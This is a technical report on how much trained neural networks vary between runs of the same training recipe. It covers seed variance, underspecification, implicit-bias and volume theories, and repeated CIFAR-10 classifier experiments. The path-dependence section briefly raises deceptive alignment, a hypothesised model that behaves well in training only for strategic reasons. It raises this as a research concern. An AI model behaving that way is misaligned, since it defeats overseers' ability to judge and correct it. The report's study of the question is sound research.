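# Which properties of trained models follow from the training procedure and which depend on the particular run

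## What it means for a property to come from the procedure or from the run

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps until the network does well on a set of examples. Chance affects this process at several points, so training the same network twice on the same data produces two different sets of weights. The two networks may still agree on nearly every measurement, or they may agree on the usual test but differ elsewhere. Anyone who wants to infer how a trained model behaves from another model, or from a description of its training, needs to know which properties recur in every run.

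In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned (further trained) Google's language model BERT 100 times on the same collection of sentence pairs. The task was to judge whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second. On held-out pairs from the same collection, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. The scores on the held-out pairs gave no reason to expect this difference between the models.

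The held-out pairs in that experiment were in-distribution, meaning they came from the same source as the training data. The swapped pairs were out-of-distribution, meaning they differed systematically from the training data. A procedure is underspecified if it can produce models that score alike on in-distribution inputs but behave differently on out-of-distribution ones.

### Recipe, run and seed

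A training procedure, or recipe, is everything the developer specifies before training: the architecture, the data, the objective, the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights), the schedule, and the distributions that random choices are drawn from. A run is one execution of a recipe, which makes its own random draws and produces one set of weights. The seed is the number that fixes those draws.

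A training procedure includes the distributions from which random values are drawn, but the particular values drawn belong to the run. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT from scratch 25 times, each time drawing the starting weights of the layers from a truncated normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. They trained it repeatedly because thousands of papers had reported on BERT's performance, but most published results relied on a few released sets of weights. It was therefore unclear whether a finding held for the "procedure" or only for one "artifact", meaning a particular set of trained weights. Repeating the training takes a lot of computation, since each of the 25 runs took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips.

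The initial weights and the order of the training examples vary between runs of almost any network. Many recipes also use data augmentation, which randomly alters each example (by cropping or flipping an image, for instance), and dropout, which sets a random part of a layer's outputs to zero during training. Reinforcement learning adds another source of variation because the model trains on its own sampled attempts, so a lucky early sample can change the data for all later updates. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) also lists the random split of the available data into training and test sets. Whether that split counts as part of the recipe or the run is a matter of convention. In this report, the data are part of the recipe and their order is part of the run.

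Hardware arithmetic is the one source of variation that no seed controls. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the sums differ slightly. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) measured a difference of 0.003% in one test of a single operation. Developers could switch the effect off in the software library tested there, but doing so reduced speed by about 15%. These small differences grow during training. When *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) held everything else constant on a graphics processor, the weights of repeated runs diverged within 100 steps and the finished models disagreed on a significant share of predictions. On an ordinary processor, the disagreement could fall to zero. The same seed therefore produces the same model only where the arithmetic is also deterministic.

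The spread in accuracy between runs is not the sum of the spreads that each source of randomness produces alone. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) varied initial weights, data order and augmentation one at a time in image classifiers. Over 4,000 runs of 64 epochs (passes through the data), changing only the initial weights gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.158 percentage points, almost the same as the 0.160 with all three varying. But after a single epoch, any one source alone gave 25–40% less variance than the three together.

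*The FID Lottery* (2026) found a milder overlap in an image generator, scored by how closely the statistics of its pictures match those of real ones. The score's standard deviation between seeds was 0.438 when everything varied, 0.336 when only the noise that the training objective injects at each step varied, 0.294 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.221 when only the data order varied. The three separate variances add up to 0.248, but the variance was only 0.192 when everything varied. When the sources interact like this, it makes little sense to attribute a property to the initialisation rather than to the run as a whole.

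### Seven levels of comparison

"Are these two models the same?" has no single answer, since a researcher can compare them at several levels.

| Level | What matches if two runs agree |
|---|---|
| Weights | the numbers themselves, perhaps after reordering interchangeable units |
| Representations | the patterns of internal activity that the same inputs produce |
| Mechanisms | the internal steps that lead from input to answer |
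| Average score | accuracy or loss over a whole test set |
| Single predictions | the answer to each test item |
| Out-of-distribution behaviour | the answers to kinds of input that training did not cover |
| Goals or values | the outcomes that the model's choices tend towards across many situations |

Two models with identical weights agree on every other row if they run under the same conditions. Agreement on another row guarantees little about the rest. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the function the network computes. Equal averages are also weak evidence that individual predictions match. Two models that are each right on 84% of items could disagree on as many as 32% of them if their errors never coincided.

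A property may come from the training procedure at one level and from the run at another. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. Two rules always gave the same answer on the training strings. The first accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets, and the second also requires proper nesting. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on similar held-out strings. On strings such as ")(", which have equal counts but improper nesting, the models fell mostly into two clusters, one per rule, with a small third group that judged strings by their first symbol alone.

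That split is partly due to the models' settings rather than chance. The 270 models cover 18 combinations of depth, number of attention heads and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), with 15 runs of each. No one-layer model learned nesting, whereas some models with two or three layers did and others didn't, depending on the settings and the seed. The training procedure therefore limited which rules a model could learn, and among the deeper models the particular run helped determine which one it learned. Even models that learned nesting could use different types of attention head to track the brackets.

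The average score is usually the steadiest of the seven, but it can still vary widely between runs. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained a language model eight times with an ordinary recipe, changing only the initial weights and the data order. Five runs ended with a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7 (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better). The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5.

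At the later levels, one input on which two models clearly differ is enough to show that the run matters, but no finite number of matching answers can show that it never does. It is even harder to tell whether goals depend on the run, because researchers have to infer them from behaviour or internals.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose someone trains several models with each of several recipes and measures one property, Y, in all of them. The law of total variance splits the spread in two:

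Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | recipe]) + E[Var(Y | recipe)]

The first term is the variance of the recipe means, and the second is the average variance among runs of the same recipe. Dividing the first by the total gives the share of the variation that the recipe accounts for.

Suppose two recipes, equally represented, have mean scores of 60 and 70, with a standard deviation of 2 between runs of the same recipe. Each mean lies 5 points from the overall average of 65, so the variance of the means is 25, and the variance within a recipe is 2², or 4. The recipe accounts for 25/29 of the total variance, about 86%, and someone who knows the recipe can predict the score of a new run fairly well. If the means are instead 30 and 34 and the standard deviation between runs is 15, the variance of the means is 4, the variance within a recipe is 225, and the recipe's share is 4/229, or about 2%. The second recipe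 is still better on average, but an observer could learn almost nothing about which is which from a single run of each.

Real measurements need a third term, for noise in measuring a single model:

total variance = variance of recipe means + average variance between runs + measurement noise

A test set is only a sample, so a model may score well because it happens to suit the questions chosen. This noise can account for most of the measured difference between runs. Suppose the scores of several runs have a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but would have a standard deviation of only 0.21 on the whole distribution that the test set samples. Then only about 7% of the variance in test scores would reflect real differences in quality. To account for this noise, Sellam and colleagues resample seeds and test items separately, with replacement, and record how much the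 average over seeds changes. Their method can also allow for a seed used in later fine-tuning.

The recipe's share of the variance depends on which recipes are compared. If the means were 60 and 61 instead of 60 and 70, with the same standard deviation of 2, the share would drop from 86% to 6%. The estimate is also imprecise when there are few runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation estimated from five runs is uncertain by roughly a third. The variance also doesn't show the shape of the spread. If half the runs of a recipe score 0 and half score 100, the mean is 50, but no model scores close to that. For a property that is bimodal across seeds like this, the useful number is the fraction of runs in each cluster. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), which used 80 seeds per configuration, found this pattern in grammatical generalisation.

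### Path dependence

AI safety researchers often discuss this topic as path dependence. Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on the details of its training and the course of its learning. An inductive bias is whatever leads training to one solution rather than others that fit the data equally well. When path dependence is at its highest, what a network happens to learn early differs between runs and shapes everything after it. At the other extreme, runs end in much the same place whatever the order of learning, and late training often replaces early structures. The degree of path dependence affects whether a check made halfway through training remains valid at the end. It also matters for arguments about deceptive alignment, the worry that a model might behave well in training only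 for strategic reasons.

Hebbar and Hubinger treat the term as a label for a cluster of claims, and break it into eight questions:

- How much do final models differ when only the seed changes?
- How much do they differ when the set-up changes slightly, as between two laboratories with the same general approach and different implementation details?
- Do the differences form a few distinct clusters or a continuum?
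- Does a model enter one cluster early and stay there, returning to it after a small disturbance?
- Can an inspection in mid-training predict the final model?
- Do small early interventions, such as a few special training examples, change the outcome?
- Do the circuits (internal mechanisms) learned early survive to the end?
- Is there a closed-form inductive bias, that is, a way to tell which of two solutions training will favour by examining only the solutions, without retracing the order of learning?

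They suspected that the answers go together but said they had no proof, and they left open how consistency over time relates to consistency between runs. If path dependence is a single scale, then when runs differ from each other, each run's outcome should be predictable from its state partway through training. Some later evidence doesn't fit this well. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) trained language models on ambiguous grammar and found that training loss and in-distribution accuracy were consistent across seeds, but out-of-distribution accuracy settled down in some runs and kept oscillating in others. An oscillating run's out-of-distribution accuracy is hard to predict from either another run or the run's own checkpoint a few thousand steps earlier.

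People most often confuse the first two questions on the list, which are how much an outcome varies by chance and how far a small deliberate change can move it. This distinction was central to an exchange under the post. One participant offered to bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures because results replicate. Another commenter disagreed, citing a toy network 500 units wide. Trained normally, the network learned one boundary between two classes of points. Trained with a penalty on the size of its weights for only about the first 100 steps, it learned a different boundary, which persisted for at least 5,000 steps after the penalty was removed.

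The same commenter then gave the general argument. If all but one in 10^15 random starts led to the same end state, replication would look perfect, and nobody would ever find the rare outcome by rerunning the recipe. But picking out an outcome of probability 10^-15 takes only log2(10^15), or about 50, bits of selection, equivalent to halving the field of possibilities 50 times. A simple intervention in training can supply that much because it shifts the odds directly instead of searching through random starts. The toy network illustrates the idea, but no one measured how rarely the altered boundary turns up by chance.

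The first participant replied that they agreed about what happens and disagreed about the term "path-dependent", which should not apply, in this participant's view, if the path makes no difference across the random draws of normal training. The variance split describes the case without that term. A run that begins with 100 penalised steps follows a different recipe from one that does not, so the effect appears as a difference between recipe means, and the variance between runs of either recipe may still be close to zero. A property can therefore be wholly predictable from the procedure and still depend on a detail that a short description of the procedure would leave out.

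## What mathematical theory says about the influence of the starting point

The smallest model in which the starting weights can matter has two weights, w1 and w2, and predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2. Suppose there is one training example, with input (1, 1) and target 2. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit it perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (−5, 7). Gradient descent moves each weight repeatedly in the direction that reduces the loss. With the loss ½(w1 + w2 − 2)² and a learning rate (step size) of η, one step is:

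w1 ← w1 − η(w1 + w2 − 2)

w2 ← w2 − η(w1 + w2 − 2)

Training changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference w1 − w2 stays at its starting value. A run that starts at (0, 0) keeps a difference of 0 and ends at (1, 1). A run that starts at (1, −1) keeps a difference of 2 and ends at (2, 0). Both runs reach zero training error because the training example does not constrain w1 − w2, but on the new input (1, 0) they predict 1 and 2 respectively.

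### How weight decay erases the start

Weight decay adds a penalty of ½λ(w1² + w2²) to the loss, which shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ at every step, on top of the usual update. The usual update still cancels out of the difference d = w1 − w2, which leaves:

d ← (1 − ηλ)d

After k steps the difference is (1 − ηλ)^k times its starting value. It halves every −ln 2 / ln(1 − ηλ) steps, or about 0.693/(ηλ) when ηλ is small. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, it halves every 693 steps.

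Fitting the data is much faster. With the same settings, the gap between the sum w1 + w2 and its final value shrinks by about 20% per step. After 100 steps both runs fit the training example almost equally well, but on the input (1, 0) they still predict 0.995 and 1.90. After 5,000 steps they predict 0.995 and 1.002. So the prediction depends on the run if training stops early, but only on the procedure if training continues long enough. The final fit is slightly worse, since the sum settles at 4/(2 + λ), or 1.990, instead of 2.

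Deeper models also have quantities that plain gradient descent preserves. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model with two weights in sequence, which predicts a·b·x. With infinitesimally small steps, gradient descent leaves a² − b² unchanged, while adding weight decay multiplies it by e^(−2λt), where λ is the weight decay strength and t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Whatever remains of a² − b² doesn't affect this model's predictions, because all runs that fit the data have the same product ab.

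Das and colleagues also estimate how quickly other parts of a training procedure erase the influence of the starting point. Over K steps with batches of b examples, the random choice of examples contributes forgetting on the order of Kη²/b, and weight decay contributes Kηλ. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's step using its recent gradients, contribute Kη. For 100,000 steps with η = 0.001, b = 128 and λ = 0.0005, these come to about 0.0008, 0.05 and 100 respectively. A value well below 1 means that most of the starting point's influence remains. The derivations cover only simple linear networks, but their experiments on image classifiers broadly show the same ranking.

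Runs can end in different places even when the starting point no longer has any influence. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a random batch of examples, which makes the steps noisy. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) models SGD with a constant learning rate as a process that approaches an optimum and then keeps moving randomly around it. In this model, the long-run distribution of the weights doesn't depend on the start, but each run stops at a different point around the optimum.

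Noise can remove the starting point's influence only in the directions in which it moves the weights. In the two-weight example, every gradient moves both weights equally, so noise in the gradients cannot change the difference between them. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) finds that SGD would match a standard method of random sampling if its noise were constant and equally strong in every direction, a condition the two-weight model does not meet.

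### Classification and the maximum margin

In some classification problems, the influence of the starting weights fades even without weight decay. Suppose the two-weight model must give a positive output for (1, 1) and a negative one for (−1, −1). The usual losses keep falling as the outputs grow, so the weights grow without limit. The classification depends only on the weights' direction, meaning their ratio and signs.

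Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that when gradient descent trains a linear classifier on data that a flat boundary can separate, the direction of the weights converges from any starting point to that of the maximum-margin solution, the boundary farthest from the nearest training examples. Theorists call this kind of tendency the optimiser's implicit bias. According to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), many researchers believe that an implicit bias towards solutions that generalise well explains much of deep learning's success.

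The convergence is only logarithmic in time, as can be seen in the two-weight model. With an exponential loss e^−(w1 + w2) and infinitesimal steps, both weights again grow by equal amounts, so their difference stays constant. If their sum starts at 0, it is ln(1 + 2t) at time t. The run from (0, 0) points along (1, 1), the maximum-margin direction, as soon as training begins. The run from (1, −1) reaches about (8.25, 6.25) at t = 1,000,000. The difference between its weights is then 14% of their sum, and this percentage does not halve until t is about 2 × 10^12.

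The two runs give opposite answers on the input (1, −1.1) until t reaches roughly 9 × 10^17. The theorem guarantees that they eventually agree, but no practical training run lasts that long.

In 2019, Lyu and Li extended the result to deep networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) have this property if they have no bias terms. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) lists their paper and Soudry's among the results showing convergence to large-margin solutions. But the guarantee is weaker for deep networks. Any direction the weights settle into satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum of the margin, but many directions may satisfy these conditions, including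 some without the largest margin.

A small change to the example leaves several possible end points. Suppose the model predicts w1²·x1 + w2²·x2, which is a two-layer network whose layers share their weights. Under the same exponential loss, both weights grow in proportion to their current size, so their ratio never changes. A run that starts from (1, 1) weighs the two inputs equally, and a run that starts from (2, 1) weighs them 4 to 1. The two trained models have equal margins on the training data once their weights are scaled to the same length, but they classify the input (1, −2) differently however long training lasts.

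### Why individual weights differ even when behaviour does not

Swapping hidden units within a layer doesn't change the function a network computes, so a layer of n distinct units has n! equivalent weight settings, one for each ordering. A layer of 10 units has 3,628,800, and two such layers together have about 1.3 × 10^13. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the output unchanged, so every setting belongs to a continuous family of equivalent ones.

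Standard training procedures draw the initial weights of all units in a layer from the same distribution and update them by the same rule, so every ordering of the final units is equally likely. The role of the seventh unit in a layer, for example, therefore depends on the run, even if every run produces a unit with that role somewhere in the layer. Comparing weights from two runs without first matching the corresponding units thus exaggerates how different the trained networks are. Some randomness at the start is necessary, because units that begin with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical updates and never specialise.

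### Very wide networks

Theorists can often calculate exactly what happens as the number of hidden units, n, goes to infinity. Whether the random starting point still affects the result in that limit depends on how the output scales with n.

Suppose a network has n units whose initial contributions to the output are independent, with mean zero and variance v. If the network divides their sum by √n, the initial output has variance nv/n = v at any width. An infinitely wide network of this kind starts as a random function drawn from a known Gaussian process. If the network divides by n instead, the variance is nv/n² = v/n, which falls to zero as n grows. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 units cuts the variance to a quarter and halves the standard deviation.

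In his doctoral thesis, Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, describes what training does under the √n scaling when the steps are also infinitesimal. Training becomes a linear problem, governed by a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel, k(x, x′), which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. For squared error, the function at the end of training is:

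f_end(x) = f_start(x) + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − f_start(X))

X is the set of training inputs, y their targets and K the table of kernel values between training inputs. The two-weight model follows the same formula, with k(x, x′) = x·x′. For the run that starts at (1, −1) and the new input (1, 0), f_start is 1, the kernel value between the new input and the training input is 1, K is 2 and the initial error on the training example is 2. The formula gives 1 + 1 × ½ × 2 = 2, as before.

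Infinite width alone therefore doesn't make the trained function deterministic. The kernel is the same in every run, but f_start is random, and part of it remains in the trained function's output on new inputs. That output is deterministic only if the network starts with zero output, or if someone averages it over many runs.

Under the 1/n scaling, the initial output vanishes as the width n goes to infinity, and the whole course of training can become deterministic even though the internal features change. At finite width, small fluctuations remain, and their variance should fall roughly as 1/n, but only while they stay small. If training passes near a point where the paths to two solutions diverge, a tiny difference can determine which solution a run reaches, and runs may then differ much more at the end than they did at the start.

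Most practical networks are also too narrow for the limit with fixed features to describe them well. In Mingard's thesis, a classifier for handwritten digits needed a final layer about 1,000 units wide to reach zero training error when its earlier layers were frozen at their random initial values. When all layers were trained, 20 units were enough.

### Training as random sampling

Another line of theory treats the trained network as a random draw and asks about its distribution. Imagine drawing all the weights at random from the initial distribution, many times, and noting which function each draw computes. The share of draws that give a function f is its prior probability, P(f), which amounts to the volume of weight settings that produce it. Now discard every draw that makes a mistake on the training set S. The share of f among the remaining draws is:

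P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. If three functions fit, with prior probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, they make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the remaining draws. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, argue that SGD finds functions in roughly these proportions, as though each run were one of the draws that fit.

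They tested this on a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on 10,000 images to tell odd digits from even ones. They identified each function by its answers on 100 test images, so about 1.3 × 10^30 functions were possible. They trained the network a million times with SGD and compared the results with a million draws from the infinite-width approximation to random sampling. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the random draws. The 913 functions that appeared in both sets accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the draws, and a few tens of functions made up 90% of each set. For the most common functions, their frequencies in the two sets usually agreed within a factor of ten.

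This is strong evidence for wide networks on an easy task, though the comparison covers only test images like those in training. The prior also didn't determine every detail, since other optimisers and batch sizes measurably shifted the frequencies.

Some functions have much more volume than others because they leave more weights free. For example, a network might have 10 hidden units with 10 incoming weights each, where every weight is −1, 0 or 1. If a function needs only two units, the other eight can have outgoing weights of zero, which leaves their 80 incoming weights free. That gives 3^80, or about 1.5 × 10^38, ways to compute the function. A function that needs eight units leaves only 20 weights free, which gives about 3.5 × 10^9 ways. Counting the possible orderings of the units narrows this gap by a factor of only about 20,000.

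*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) builds on this redundancy to show that, given enough data from a small network, solutions that generalise badly make up only a small share of the weight settings that fit the data. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends the argument to continuous weights. If a network of width w and depth d can explain the data, a random network of width W and depth D that fits n examples has an error rate of at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This bound grows in proportion to W, although the number of weights grows as W². Two such networks can disagree substantially on at most twice that share of inputs, but the guarantee covers only inputs drawn from the training distribution.

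### The dispute over volume

These theorems concern random sampling and don't establish whether SGD behaves the same way. *Loss landscapes are all you need* (Chiang et al.) argues that it largely does. The paper's volume hypothesis holds that solutions that generalise well occupy far more of weight space than solutions that fit the training data but generalise badly, so the optimiser's own bias is secondary. Its Guess and Check method drew weights at random until a network made no training errors, and the resulting networks performed much like ones trained with SGD.

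*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced much of this similarity to the way Chiang and colleagues had initialised SGD. Drawing each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 made the outputs so large that the loss was nearly zero as soon as the network fitted the data, and learning practically stopped. With this initialisation, on a task with 16 training images, SGD scored 83.6% on test images and Guess and Check scored 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, SGD rose to 96.3%, while Guess and Check hardly changed. Making the network wider also helped SGD but not Guess and Check, and making it deeper hurt both. But Guess and Check is too slow for larger training sets. A function that labels images at random fits 16 of them only once in 65,536 tries on average, and each further image halves the odds.

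Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied larger training sets with a method from statistical physics that estimates how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. To make this feasible they used networks whose weights could only be −1 or 1, and even so some estimates took about three weeks of computation. For their basic network on handwritten digits, the results were:

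| Training images | Typical random solution | SGD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 27.4 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 11.7 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 6.7 points |

The gap generally shrank with more data in the other networks too, though not with every increase. This fits both the poor results for random sampling on tiny training sets and the better ones on larger sets. It doesn't show that the gap would disappear in a modern network with continuous weights.

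Other recent work also supports the volume hypothesis only partly. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves for matrix factorisation, a simplified relative of deep learning, that random solutions generalise worse as width grows and better as depth grows. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) reports smaller volumes around networks that generalised badly. It describes this as "broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis" but calls for more research. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) derives a number of examples that is enough for random solutions to generalise. It tests this result on 1,000 randomly sampled linear networks, avoiding SGD because it might favour particular regions of the solutions.

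Das and colleagues challenge the importance of the initial prior more directly. They argue that the preference for simple functions that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, which can erase the effect of the initial weights. However, their evidence concerns the overall scale of the initial weights, which is part of the training procedure. Different seeds could still produce different models even if training completely erased the effect of that scale.

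### What the sampling view predicts about spread

If training works like sampling, the procedure fixes a distribution over functions and each run draws one function from it. The more concentrated that distribution is, the more the runs agree. In the experiment with odd and even digits, about half of the runs produced the same function, which made a single error. Two runs would therefore give identical answers on all 100 test images at least a quarter of the time.

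The disagreements should also cluster on particular images. Mingard and colleagues found that the chance of an error varied widely from image to image, and that errors on different images were nearly independent. If a fraction p of runs misclassify an image, two runs disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is about 2% when p is 1% and 50% when p is 50%.

Under the same theory, runs can differ much more on out-of-distribution inputs. If two rules both fit the training data and have similar volumes, some runs should learn one rule and some the other, and adding data on which the rules agree will not change the proportions. Li and colleagues found such a split in their brackets experiment, but nobody has shown that its proportions match the volumes of the two rules.

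Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how these volumes change the balance between solutions as data accumulate. Near a solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^c, where c is the *learning coefficient* (usually written as λ, the letter used above for weight decay). In the two-weight regression example, the weights with a loss below ε form a strip whose width is proportional to ε^½, so c is ½. If only one pair of weights fitted the data, the region would be a small disc with an area proportional to ε, and c would be 1. A lower coefficient means that more nearby settings work almost as well.

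With n training examples, the total weight that Bayesian sampling gives to a region is roughly e^(−nL) · n^(−c), where L is the region's lowest average loss and c is larger for more complex solutions. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.01 and c = 5, while a more complex one fits perfectly and has c = 10. Ignoring constant factors, the simple solution has more weight until n reaches about 4,200, after which the complex one does. Random draws should split between the two when n is near 4,200 and mostly agree when it is far from that value. However, the theory describes an ideal sampler, and SGD may remain in whichever region it reaches first.

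Mingard's thesis gives two reasons to expect real runs to depart from ideal sampling. The first is that trained networks are often more consistent than random draws. In the small networks of the original study, the optimiser typically produced the functions that are common under sampling even more often than sampling would. In a separate test, networks with very large initial weights had an average error of 9.81% after training, against 41.0% for individual random draws. A majority vote over many trained networks would have matched a majority vote over many random draws on all but one test image. Training had therefore brought individual networks closer to the majority answer, with much less spread than sampling predicts.

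Training can also change which answers are common. For a convolutional network on small colour photographs, the trained networks and the randomly drawn networks had similar overall scores, 85.3% and 83.9%. But the randomly drawn networks misclassified two of the images about 75% of the time, while the trained networks misclassified them only about 5% of the time. On a task like this one, the volumes at the start of training are a poor guide to which images runs will disagree on.

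## Repeated training of image classifiers and other small networks

A small image classifier can train in under a minute, so researchers can repeat the same training procedure thousands of times and measure how much the results vary. Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The usual network is a ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcuts that let signals skip layers. The number after the name is the number of layers.

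Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, ran a ResNet-9 recipe 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, test accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. For most of the benchmark's history, the two best published methods differed by less than one point, so a spread of 1.4 points would seem important if the higher-scoring runs really were better classifiers.

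### Whether a lucky run is a better model

Jordan split the test images into two halves of 5,000. A run that is really better than others should do well on both halves. After four epochs, the runs that did well on one half largely did well on the other. After 64 epochs, a run's scores on the two halves were almost unrelated. Runs that ranked in the top quarter on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

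Errors on different test images are nearly independent across runs. For example, of the 60,000 networks, 36.2% classified image 776 correctly and 60.7% classified image 796 correctly. If these successes were independent, 21.97% of networks (0.362 × 0.607) would get both right, and 21.83% did. Among roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points.

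Each image therefore behaves like a biased coin that every run tosses once. If a fraction εᵢ of runs misclassify image i, independence implies that the variance of the error rate on n images is:

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For the 64-epoch runs, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. Jordan proves that multiplying the difference between the observed and predicted variances by n/(n − 1) gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in true error rate between runs, where the true error rate is the rate over the whole distribution the test images were drawn from. The difference, 0.149² − 0.145², is about 0.0012, and its square root is 0.034 (Jordan's unrounded figures give 0.033). So the runs differ in true accuracy by only a few hundredths of a point, and the rest of the spread comes from the choice of test images.

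For networks trained for only four epochs, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.22 points, but the observed value was 0.56, which implies a true standard deviation of 0.52. These networks differed in quality, and further training removed nearly all of the difference.

The training recipe also affects how much accuracy varies between runs. Removing data augmentation lowered average accuracy to about 87.5%, as did removing 80% of the training images, but the runs without augmentation had 3.5 times as much variance as the runs with fewer images. Doubling the learning rate from its best value of 0.5 raised the standard deviation of test-set accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 percentage points, but the estimated variance in true accuracy grew fivefold.

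### Why the variance on a test set is unavoidable

Jordan derives the differences in errors between equally good networks from calibration, a property that earlier researchers had found to hold approximately for groups of independently trained networks. Calibration means that if 30–40% of runs label certain images "cat", then about 30–40% of those images are cats.

With two classes the argument is short. Suppose a fraction q of runs call an image positive. If the group is calibrated, images like this one are positive with probability q. A randomly chosen run makes an error when the image is positive and the run calls it negative, which has probability q(1 − q), or when the reverse happens, which has the same probability. The average error rate on such images is therefore 2q(1 − q). The variance of the error between runs, for any one of these images, is q(1 − q), exactly half as much. Averaging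 over all images, and treating the differences in true accuracy as negligible, gives:

variance of test-set error ≈ error rate / 2n

A training recipe with an 8% error rate and 10,000 test images would have a variance of 0.08/20,000, or a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Jordan checked this formula, the error rate divided by twice the number of test images, on the 511 two-class tasks that can be made by splitting the ten CIFAR-10 classes in two. It accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the measured spread. As long as the group of trained networks stays calibrated, the variance falls only if the error rate falls or the test set grows, so choosing better seeds cannot remove it.

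If each run gives an image one of two labels with probability q, two independent runs disagree about that image with probability 2q(1 − q). When the training recipe is calibrated, each run also mislabels such images at this rate, so two runs should disagree on about as many images as either gets wrong. Two runs of a classifier with 90% accuracy should therefore disagree on about one image in ten, even if they have the same true accuracy.

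### Picard's search for good seeds

These results bear on a widely read paper, Picard's *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), whose title includes the PyTorch command for setting the random seed. Picard trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, for 30 seconds each. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points and a range of 89.01% to 90.83%. Longer training with 500 seeds gave an average of 90.70% and a range of 90.14% to 91.41%. Picard observed that the spread stopped shrinking once training had converged, and concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others.

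That conclusion does not follow, because independent errors would also produce a stable spread, and Picard did not test whether the best seeds kept their advantage on new images. Picard's best and worst seeds differed by 1.82 points, which is also unremarkable, since ten thousand draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.23 points typically span about 1.8. With ten classes, Jordan's two-class formula gives only an upper limit on the calibration noise, but for Picard's error rate that limit is 0.22 points, close to the whole observed standard deviation. Some real variation between seeds may remain, since the training was short.

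Picard's practical warning still holds despite the objection. Researchers who try many small changes and report the best score are also unintentionally searching through seeds. Picard fine-tuned three pre-trained networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with 50 seeds each and still found gaps of 0.4 to 0.5 points between the best and worst runs. A gain of that size from a single run is weak evidence that a new method is better.

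### How small a difference produces the full spread

The runs described so far differed in everything that a seed controls. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen varied one source of randomness at a time, with 100 runs of a ResNet-14 for each. They then looked for the smallest change that would have the same effect. They moved one weight in the first layer to the next number the computer can represent, a change of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in their example, and kept everything else identical.

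| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Rounding on the graphics processor | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| Everything | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One weight, by one bit | 0.21 | 10.6% |

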